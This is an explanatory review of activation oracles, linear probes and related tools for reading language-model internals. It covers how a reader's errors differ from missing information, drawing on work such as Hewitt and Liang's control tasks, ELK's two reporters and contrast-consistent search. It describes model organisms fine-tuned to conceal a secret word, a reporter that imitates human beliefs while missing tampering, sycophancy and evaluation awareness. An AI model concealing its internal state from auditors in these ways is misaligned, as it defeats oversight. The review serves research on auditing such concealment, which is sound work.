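# Whether Learned Readers of Model Internals Report What Is Represented, and How to Tell the Reader's Errors from Missing Information

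## What learned readers are and how their answers can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a medium-sized model. At each token position, every layer computes an update from the numbers at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the numbers already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, which is a vector of thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and these scores determine what text comes next.

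Nobody chooses what these vectors contain, because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The text a model produces is only a partial guide to what it has learned, since it may carry information about its user, or about whether the conversation looks like a test, without writing any of it. Safety researchers want access to that information because a flaw that testing misses may show up later. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic read the activations of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, during the audit before its release.

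A person cannot make sense of several thousand numbers, so a tool has to turn them into words. The newest tools are language models trained for this task, which makes them flexible but also gives them gaps, tendencies and knowledge of their own. We call the trained tool the reader and the model under study the target model (some papers use "subject model"). When the reader gives a wrong answer, or none, the cause may be in either model.

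### From a fixed formula to a trained model

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, as targets that play the word game Taboo. One copy has the secret word "leaf" and gives clues without saying the word. Researchers call such a system a model organism. They deliberately add the hidden property so they can score what a tool reports about it.

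The logit lens involves the least learning of any tool that could be applied to the target model. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the model's own output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. The result is a ranking of single tokens. If "leaf" ranks near the top, the activation already points in the direction from which the model would write "leaf". The lens misses information that later layers have yet to convert into that form, and it cannot express anything longer than a token.

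A linear probe is a small classifier. Researchers gather activations *h* for which they know whether a property holds, then fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive when it holds and negative when it does not. Barez and colleagues report that such work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could predict sentence length, syntactic categories or semantic roles from a layer's activations. To train a probe for "leaf", a researcher needs leaf and non-leaf examples, and so must already suspect that the activations represent "leaf".

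Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, require no training and use a whole language model as the reader. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes their shared procedure. A researcher takes the activation at the last token of the input and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", while a copy of the model processes that prompt. The copy then completes the sentence. It was not trained on activations inserted this way, and its output can be nonsense.

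*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language, and proposed a method for it called Latent Interpretation Tuning. To build the training data, Pan and colleagues put an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", in front of an ordinary message and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They ran the target model on the message, inserted the resulting activations into a copy of the model, and fine-tuned the copy to give the written answers.

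In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea with broader training. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer any natural-language question about activations inserted into its early layers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, takes no question. One model describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

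### One question to an activation oracle

Suppose a researcher wants the secret word of the leaf model. With the procedure of Karvonen and colleagues, the query runs as follows.

1. The researcher runs the leaf model on a target prompt. One that Karvonen and colleagues used reads "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The model refuses, or offers a clue.
2. During the run, software copies the residual stream at one layer, usually the one halfway up, which in Qwen3-8B is layer 18. It may copy the vector at a single token or at every token. Call the vectors *v₁* to *v_K*.
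3. The researcher writes an oracle prompt: the layer number, then *K* question marks as placeholders, then the question, here "What is the secret word in this text?"
4. The oracle starts to process that prompt. After its second layer, the software adds each captured vector to the residual stream at the matching question mark, scaled to the size of what is already there: *h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖*.
5. The remaining layers work on the mixture, and the oracle generates its answer one token at a time, as a chatbot would.

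The scaling lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers without separate calibration. It keeps the direction of *v* but discards its length, so the oracle cannot recover anything that the target encodes in the length alone. Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer but switched to addition when the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training. Bersia and Gaintseva add their vectors much deeper, at layer 18 of the oracle.

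The oracle never receives the text of the target prompt, so its answer can only come from some mixture of the captured vectors, the wording of the question, and what its own weights contain.

### What the training rewards

Karvonen and colleagues trained each open-model oracle on about a million examples, which took about ten hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B. All the training activations came from the original model before any fine-tuning, so activations from a model fine-tuned to hide a word fall outside the oracle's training data.

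The smallest part of the mix, 64,000 examples, consists of Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, the standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no classification questions, 48,000 from each of seven datasets on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The remaining 600,000 train the oracle to predict the text just before or just after the captured activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives rounded totals of 60,000, 300,000 and 600,000 and labels the middle group "system prompt extraction", but the original paper's appendix shows that the middle group is the classification questions and the smallest group is the system-prompt questions.

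System-prompt questions in the training data reward fluent, conversational answers about a model's character and instructions. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the activations often do not contain the answers to these questions, and that the oracle's best strategy is then to guess or stay vague. The format gives this some support, because in half of these examples the oracle receives a window of only one to three tokens and must still answer about an earlier instruction.

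The yes-or-no items reward a firm answer about a property that someone else has named. Karvonen and colleagues used a single activation in two-thirds of these items, because an oracle given a full sequence of activations can reconstruct the text and classify that instead.

Context prediction makes up 60% of the examples and rewards such reconstruction. The oracle must predict 1 to 20 tokens according to the paper's main text, or 1 to 50 according to its appendix. The predicted tokens do not overlap with the captured ones, so the oracle cannot succeed by copying alone. But Bauer and colleagues object that predicting how a web page continues requires knowing the preceding text and little else about the model's state.

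Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training mix teaches the oracle to express uncertainty, and it often answers even when its confidence is low.

### Five facts that can come apart

Suppose the oracle replies "tree" or "the assistant is unsure". To find out why it gave that reply, a researcher has to distinguish five facts about the word "leaf".

1. The target model writes it. Anyone can check this by reading the output.
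2. It is decodable from the target's activations. Some specified method, such as a linear probe or the logit lens, recovers it at some layer and token. A word can be decodable by one method and not by another.
3. The target model uses it. Something the model does depends on the information, so that removing or changing it would change the clues. Only an intervention on the activations tests this directly.
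4. The reader encodes it. After the vectors go in, a probe on the reader's own activations can recover the word.
5. The reader's answer contains it. Bersia and Gaintseva call a concept that an oracle can put into words "AO-verbalizable"; the wider term is verbalizable.

In the leaf model, the word should be decodable but absent from the text, since the fine-tuning was meant to produce that result. Less obviously, a model may not use information that can be decoded from it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes that identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even when the user had asked about something unrelated, but they warn against concluding that the model was thinking of leaves while it answered. Fine-tuning may leave a permanent mark on every activation, and because the same fine-tuned copies supplied both training and test examples, the probes may have learned to recognise the copy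 rather than the concept. The target may also use a fact stored in a form that the chosen method cannot decode.

A reader's answers can also differ from what its own activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva found oracles whose activations still identified the hidden word when their answers left it out. An oracle can answer "leaf" correctly, by luck or by inference, when the vectors contain no information about that word.

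### Why an answer may be missing

A reader may answer wrongly because the information is missing from the activations. A leaf model doesn't need to represent its secret word while writing out a soup recipe. Even a fact that the target can state on request may be absent from the captured vector. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies, showed them a sentence containing only a person's name, and asked an oracle for that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for the open models got about 14% right. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when the questions were open-ended, but scored about 55%, close to chance, on yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations did not hold the facts robustly, in which case the 14% reflects the target's limitations as much as the oracle's.

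The information may sit at a different layer or token from the ones the reader was given. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that secret words become readable in a run of consecutive layers in four target models. The three depths used in oracle training cover only part of that run. Karvonen and colleagues got worse results on all three of their secret-keeping tests from activations three-quarters of the way through the model than from activations halfway through. The choice of tokens also mattered. For the Taboo models, a single vector from the marker that opens the assistant's turn worked better than the full sequence, but the full sequence worked better on their other tests. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it had only the final token, and 2.10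 when it had the last fifty.

Sometimes the vector holds the information and the reader fails to extract it. The usual sign is that a simpler tool succeeds on the same activations. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether a probe and an oracle could distinguish cases where a user's stated preference had swayed the target's answer from cases where it had not. They scored both tools by AUC, the probability that a tool ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The probe scored 0.77, and the oracle scored 0.60 when given the assistant's whole turn. Because they scored the probe on its own training data, the true gap is probably smaller.

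It can be hard to tell whether a reader failed to extract information or the target's activations didn't contain it. For example, oracles do badly on activations from the lowest tenth of a model's layers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this may be because those layers hold less of the relevant information or because the oracle never saw such layers in training, but their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

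Lastly, the reader may extract the information but fail to state it in its answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the level of chance, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUC of 0.83. The information had reached the output layer, but the default answer hid it. Bauer and colleagues think this largely explains the near-chance results of Jakkli and colleagues. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because those results were also AUCs, and a uniform lean towards "No" lowers an AUC only if it is computed from the final answers rather than the scores.

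Open questions have the same weakness. In some cases where repeated free answers never named the secret word, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* still recovered it by comparing the probabilities the oracle gave to a fixed list of candidates. An oracle may also give a word closely related to the right one, such as "foliage", which an exact-match score counts as a miss. An answer can also be too vague to be informative. Jakkli and colleagues classed 49.4% of the responses in one set of 77 queries as generic, along the lines of "the model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any mathematics problem.

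### Why an answer may be false

A reader can give false answers by drawing on its own knowledge. In its account of the method, Anthropic gives the example of a target that has registered several traits of a user but never combined them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle with access to the same traits might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target's. A linear probe is less prone to this error because a weighted sum can do little reasoning. Li and colleagues describe the issue in terms of privileged information, which can be obtained from a model's internals but not from its input or output text. If a reader names a person's home country, it may have found the country in the target's activations, or it may have found only the person's name and supplied the country from memory.

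The reader's knowledge also leads it to confabulate, making confident, specific statements that the activation does not support. Jakkli and colleagues captured activations while a model worked out how many ways plates can be arranged around a table. The oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", a standard exercise in the same branch of mathematics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the same pattern in NLAs. When a passage refers to a historical dynasty, a description may get the theme right but falsely claim that the passage mentions a particular king.

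Text inversion is a second source of error. The reader reconstructs the words near the captured token and answers from those, without reading anything further about the target's state. Suppose the leaf model has just written that its word turns red in autumn and falls. An oracle could reconstruct that clue and guess the word, as anyone with the transcript could. The answer "leaf" would be correct but would reveal nothing hidden. If the user had just guessed "flower", the oracle might answer "flower" for the same reason. Bersia and Gaintseva included a condition in which the target writes controlled or uninformative text, so that the oracle has fewer clues.

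A cue in the question can also produce an answer. "What is the secret word in this text?" presupposes that there is one, and an oracle that hasn't been trained to decline will tend to supply a word whether or not the target has a secret. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model working on a puzzle about ice cubes was missing any information, it answered that the model was missing the number of fish caught on the first day. When a question lists the possible answers, a language model may also favour whichever comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore asks an oracle whether the target believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asks again with the options reversed, and averages the results. Averaging can cancel a preference for the last option, but both versions still presuppose that the target holds one belief or the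 other.

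## What can and cannot be inferred from a reader's success or failure

Researchers had trouble telling a reader's errors from missing information several years before anyone built an activation oracle. Their readers were linear probes and small neural networks, and the problem first appeared when these readers succeeded. A probe could label words almost perfectly, and researchers still could not tell whether the target model represented the labels or the probe had learned to assign them itself.

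### When a probe succeeds, which model did the work?

Suppose a probe reads the activation for each word in a sentence and names the word's part of speech with 97% accuracy. The target model may represent grammar, and the probe may have detected this. Or the activation may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that "dog" is usually a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how accurate a probe can get by memorizing a label for each word.

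They did this with what they call a control task. For every distinct word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, then attached it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might count as an adverb everywhere. The language model has no reason to represent this dictionary, because Hewitt and Liang made it up afterwards. A probe can succeed only by working out which word it is looking at and memorising the tag. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores, for the same kind of probe on the same activations:

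*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

On activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, Hewitt and Liang got these results, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer scores 97.3% on the real task and the linear probe scores 97.2%, but the hidden layer also lets the probe memorise most of an arbitrary mapping from words to labels. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to a small fraction of its size, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

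The larger probe also tended to mistakenly label "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself, which the linear probe was less able to do. An oracle makes the same kind of error when it combines several traits of a user into "Irish", and it has far more capacity to combine features than the probe.

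Low selectivity doesn't show that the target lacks the property. According to Barez and colleagues, it means a researcher cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Most questions to an oracle concern properties of whole sentences.

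One way around this is to design the control for the specific shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which keeps position as informative as before but removes any other link between the states and the labels. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

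Selectivity is hard to interpret when the probe is itself a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This was the lowest selectivity in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that the control score depends only on the probe because the labels are random. That doubt seems fair, since a probe must identify a word from the representation before it can look up the word's random tag. Hewitt and Liang themselves found that ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer.

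### How much an activation can contain

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the preference for weak probes altogether. Memorising is part of knowing a language, they argue, so there is little reason to choose a probe for being bad at it. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation *R* reduces uncertainty about a label *T*:

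*I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)*

Here *H(T)* is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and *H(T | R)* is what remains once *R* is known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but any trained probe *q* gives an upper limit on it, namely the probe's average log loss *H_q(T | R)*. It follows that

*I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)*

A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter lower bound on the information in the representation, which is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best probe available, however complex. A probe that does badly gives only a weak lower bound, so the representation could contain any amount of information above it.

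Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information about parts of speech, because one can in principle recover the word from its BERT vector and then look up the fastText one. To estimate how much each held, they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was no higher than the one for fastText, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. The shortfall must therefore be an error of the probes rather than missing information, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute it to finite training data.

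The same framework has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that computing on data cannot add information about anything else:

*I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))* for any function *c*

A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce identical activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, under this definition of information, looking for syntax in BERT's activations makes no sense, because the researcher already knows how much is there.

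For an activation oracle, the theorem implies that the input text and the target model's weights determine everything an activation contains. The weights matter for the Taboo models. In the model whose secret word is "leaf", the secret never varies, so there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, and the mutual information between an activation and the secret is zero. Across many copies with different secrets, the same prompt can produce different activations, which can carry information about the secret word that the prompt lacks.

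### Information that a particular reader can use

Pimentel and colleagues end by asking for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had offered a candidate two months earlier in a preprint, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with the example of an intercepted encrypted message. By Shannon's measure, the ciphertext contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computation could break the code. Real eavesdroppers have limited computation, so the plain text is far more useful to them.

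Their definition therefore names the observer. Let *V* be a family of readers, each of which takes an input and assigns a probability to every possible label. Then

*H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]*

*I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)*

The first line is the lowest average log loss that any reader in the family can reach given *X*. The symbol ∅ means no input. The second line, the usable information, is how much *X* lowers that loss compared with no input. It is never negative because the family must include readers that ignore their input.

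A small example shows how much depends on *V*. Suppose an activation in a Taboo model has two coordinates. The first, *a*, is +1 if the secret word names a plant and −1 if it doesn't. The second, *b*, records the same thing about the user's latest guess. All four combinations are equally common. The label *Y* is "yes" if both words name plants or neither does, and "no" otherwise. Without the activation, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so *Y* has one bit of uncertainty.

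A reader that can multiply gets *ab* = +1 whenever the answer is "yes" and −1 whenever it is "no". This leaves no uncertainty about the answer, so the activation holds one usable bit for this family of readers. A linear reader computes *w₁a + w₂b + c* and turns the sum into a probability with the standard logistic curve. Any weight on *a* or *b* improves its prediction in two of the four cases and worsens it in the other two by at least as much. Its best option is to set *w₁*, *w₂* and *c* to zero and answer 50% every time, so the same activation holds zero usable bits for linear readers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information and low usable information.

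Unlike Shannon's mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Decrypting a message increases it, and so does a network layer that computes *ab* and writes it into the residual stream, where a linear reader can find it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this to reply explicitly to Pimentel and colleagues. It accepts the theorem and concludes that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. It treats the choice of *V* as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores something.

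An activation oracle is poorly suited to testing hypotheses about the form in which an activation holds information. As *V*, the set of functions available to the reader, expands towards the set of all functions, usable information approaches Shannon information, which does not measure how easily the information can be extracted. A reader with eight billion parameters can do much of the computation itself, so its correct answer reveals little about the form of the information in the activation, and less than a linear probe's success would. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) addresses the same concern by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels, which reflects both the probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

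An oracle's failure to find a label does not show that the label is missing, even if the oracle belongs to a rich family of readers. The label probably isn't there in any practical sense if no reader in the family can find it, but the definition refers to the best reader, and an oracle is only one member. Fitting a probe to thousands of examples of the label is a reasonable attempt to approach the best member, as Hewitt and colleagues note, but nobody makes that attempt when they ask an oracle a question unlike those in its training. A linear probe can therefore beat an oracle that could, with other weights, do everything the probe does.

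Hewitt and colleagues also offer a way to ask what a representation adds to something simpler. Let *B* be a baseline, such as the word's fixed vector. They train one probe on *B* together with the activation and another on *B* with zeros in the activation's place, and subtract:

*Perf([B; activation]) − Perf([B; 0])*

The usual method of comparing a probe on the activation alone with a probe on the baseline *B* alone can mislead. If an activation recorded a word's part of speech only when the word was ambiguous, it would score below the baseline, because most words aren't ambiguous. It would seem to contain little, even though it held exactly the information the baseline lacks. Something similar happened with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The usual comparison suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. When the probe was given both the baseline and the activation,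 its improvement over the baseline alone showed that the information that depends on context persists much deeper. Only the information available from the word itself had faded. If the baseline is the full text of the conversation, this improvement measures what the activation adds to the text.

### Decodable information that the model does not use

None of these quantities depends on what the target model does with the information. Belinkov attributes this to the procedure, in which researchers train the target, freeze it, and then train the probe separately, without reference to the target's own task. He describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

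In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it and observing how BERT's behaviour changed. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the property from BERT's final-layer activations, removed the directions it relied on, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the table below, the first two columns give the accuracy of the probe and of always guessing the most common label, and the last three give BERT's word-prediction accuracy, all in percent.

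| Property | Probe | Commonest label | Words, intact | Words, property removed | Words, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries with accuracy well above chance, yet removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information harmed them far more than random deletion did. The dependency result is less convincing, because Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions to erase that property, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

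Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy and the effect of removal had a rank correlation of about 0.09. Six points are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result doesn't depend on this correlation. Its scope is limited, though, because these figures come from the final layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

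They also claim that if a probe performs at chance, the model cannot be using the information. This is too strong for a linear probe on a middle layer. In the plant example, no linear probe on that layer can recover the answer, but later layers can still compute it by combining *a* and *b*.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The readers discussed so far are probes that learn from correct labels, but for the questions that matter most in safety, nobody has correct labels for the hard cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary security system called the SmartVault to describe what can go wrong without such labels.

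Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that guards a diamond. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some may end with a thief tampering with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that footage, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. They therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

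"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person watching would conclude, and reports that.

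In every training scene the person watching is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. After undetectable tampering, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Nothing in the training data favours the translator, and any mistakes by the labellers favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and that the possibility of finding the wrong one is enough to make them distrust the method. The argument applies quite directly to activation oracles. Since a GPT model wrote the answers in Pan and colleagues' training data, an oracle that reconstructs the text and then answers as that model would can have as low a loss as one that reads the target's state. The two oracles give different answers only when the target's state differs from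 what the text suggests, which is when an auditor most needs the answer.

Rewarding a reporter for answers that respond to the predictor's internal state doesn't ensure that it translates that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the organisation where Christiano and colleagues worked, describes how a reporter can use the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a human viewer would consider possible, then describe that situation. Similarly, if an oracle's answer changes after the activations change, the oracle isn't ignoring them, but the change doesn't show what information it takes from them.

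### A consistency test that any feature can pass

If labels are the problem, one might try to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed to find what a model takes to be true by searching for a feature that is logically consistent in the way truth is. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The paper claims that few features other than truth are likely to satisfy such consistency properties in a language model.

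The method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call them *x⁺* and *x⁻*. A linear probe assigns each a probability *p*, and training minimises the sum of two terms over all pairs:

*consistency: [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]²*

*confidence: min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term prevents the probe from making the first term zero by assigning a probability of 50% to everything.

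Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also minimise the loss. For any yes-or-no feature *h* of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output *p(x⁺) = h* and *p(x⁻) = 1 − h*. If *h* is 1, the consistency term is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence term is min{1, 0}² = 0. If *h* is 0, both terms are again zero. A probe that reports only whether the number of letters is even therefore reaches the lowest possible loss. A second theorem, which covers probes with intermediate probabilities, shows that flipping both of a probe's outputs on selected questions can turn any probe into a classifier for any feature, with the same loss. This result uses a symmetrised version of the loss, which corrects a bias in the original.

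The theorems establish that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues note that training may not find them and that a linear probe may be unable to express them. They therefore tested which feature training finds in practice. They did this mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and ran each method from 50 random starting points.

In one experiment, "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the contrast-consistent probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A subtler prompt only explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost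 half the contrast-consistent probes then gave her answer on texts about companies, while other unsupervised methods mostly still predicted the correct topic.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in their experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the probe might only be detecting whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, rather than tracking a simulated person's belief. Under either explanation, a low loss does not show that the original method's probe has found what the model knows.

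They expect more sophisticated consistency tests to fail in a similar way, because a capable model represents the beliefs of many people, and those beliefs are consistent too. The experiments don't settle this conjecture, but the reasoning behind the first theorem applies to any reader. When many different reports would score equally well, we can't tell from the score which one the reader learned to give.

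### What silence is worth

Suppose now that a researcher asks whether a concept is present in a target's activations and the reader doesn't mention it. How far the researcher should lower their estimate depends on three numbers:

- the prior *π*, the probability they gave to the concept's presence before asking;
- the sensitivity *s*, the probability that the reader reports the concept when it is there;
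- the false-positive rate *f*, the probability that the reader reports it when it isn't.

By Bayes' rule,

*P(present | silence) = π(1 − s) / [ π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f) ]*

If the prior is 0.5 and the false-positive rate is 0.05, a sensitivity of 0.9 gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. A sensitivity of 0.3 gives 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. Since both researchers started at 50%, the first has learned much more than the second.

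| Prior | Sensitivity | Probability after silence | Probability after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 42% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 8% | 40% |

A reader's reports can thus be useful even if its silence is nearly uninformative. The insensitive reader rarely gives false alarms, so its report raises the probability that the concept is present from 50% to 86%. An oracle that answers "No" to almost everything behaves like this. The last two rows also show how a low probability after silence can mislead. When the insensitive reader reports nothing, the chance that the concept is present is only 8%, but the researcher had already put it at 10%.

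The formula assumes that the two rates are known, but a researcher has to measure them. Measuring the false-positive rate requires cases where the concept is absent, and measuring sensitivity requires positive controls, which are cases where the information is known to be in the activation. The invented biographies in Karvonen and colleagues' study don't qualify as positive controls, because nobody had established that the activations contained the facts.

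A small number of controls gives only a rough estimate of a reader's sensitivity. If the reader finds the concept in 9 controls out of 10, a standard 95% interval for its sensitivity extends down to about 0.55. At that sensitivity, there is still a 32% chance that the concept is present when the reader doesn't report it. With 90 out of 100, the interval extends down to about 0.82 and the chance falls to about 16%. Repeating the question does not necessarily help. If the reader misses at random, ten failures in a row to report the concept are strong evidence that it is absent, but if the reader cannot extract this kind of concept from this layer, they are no stronger evidence than one.

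A precise measurement of the reader's sensitivity on controls can still be wrong for the case at hand. Researchers usually confirm with another tool, such as a linear probe, that a control contains the information, or they put it there by fine-tuning. Controls that pass a linear probe represent the concept in a simple form, so the measured sensitivity doesn't cover concepts like the plant match that no linear probe can find. Fine-tuning on a single secret may make the model represent it in every activation, far more strongly than an ordinarily trained model represents a passing suspicion or a half-formed plan. If the control's prompt contains clues, the reader may have succeeded by text inversion, which won't help with something the target never hints at. A target trained to conceal its secret may also store it differently from one that merely has no occasion to mention it.

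The researcher can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose the reader's sensitivity on the controls is 0.9, but there is an even chance that the real case is a harder kind, on which the reader would succeed only 30% of the time. The researcher should then use the average sensitivity, 0.6. With the same prior and false-positive rate as before, if the reader does not report the concept, there is still about a 30% chance that it is present, three times the chance calculated from the controls alone.

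## Tests of whether the reader uses the activations at all

A reader's hit rate on controls means little if the reader would give the same answers without the activations. The simplest test is therefore to remove the activations and ask the same questions again.

Trained readers do extract some information from activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets held out of training, with questions such as whether a headline concerns China. The oracle received a single activation vector from near the end of the text. About half the correct answers were "yes", so an oracle that ignored the vector would have scored around 50%. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the same recipe to train an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B and reports accuracy of 92.5% for identifying a language, 85.3% for news topics and 84.1% for telling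 singular from plural subjects.

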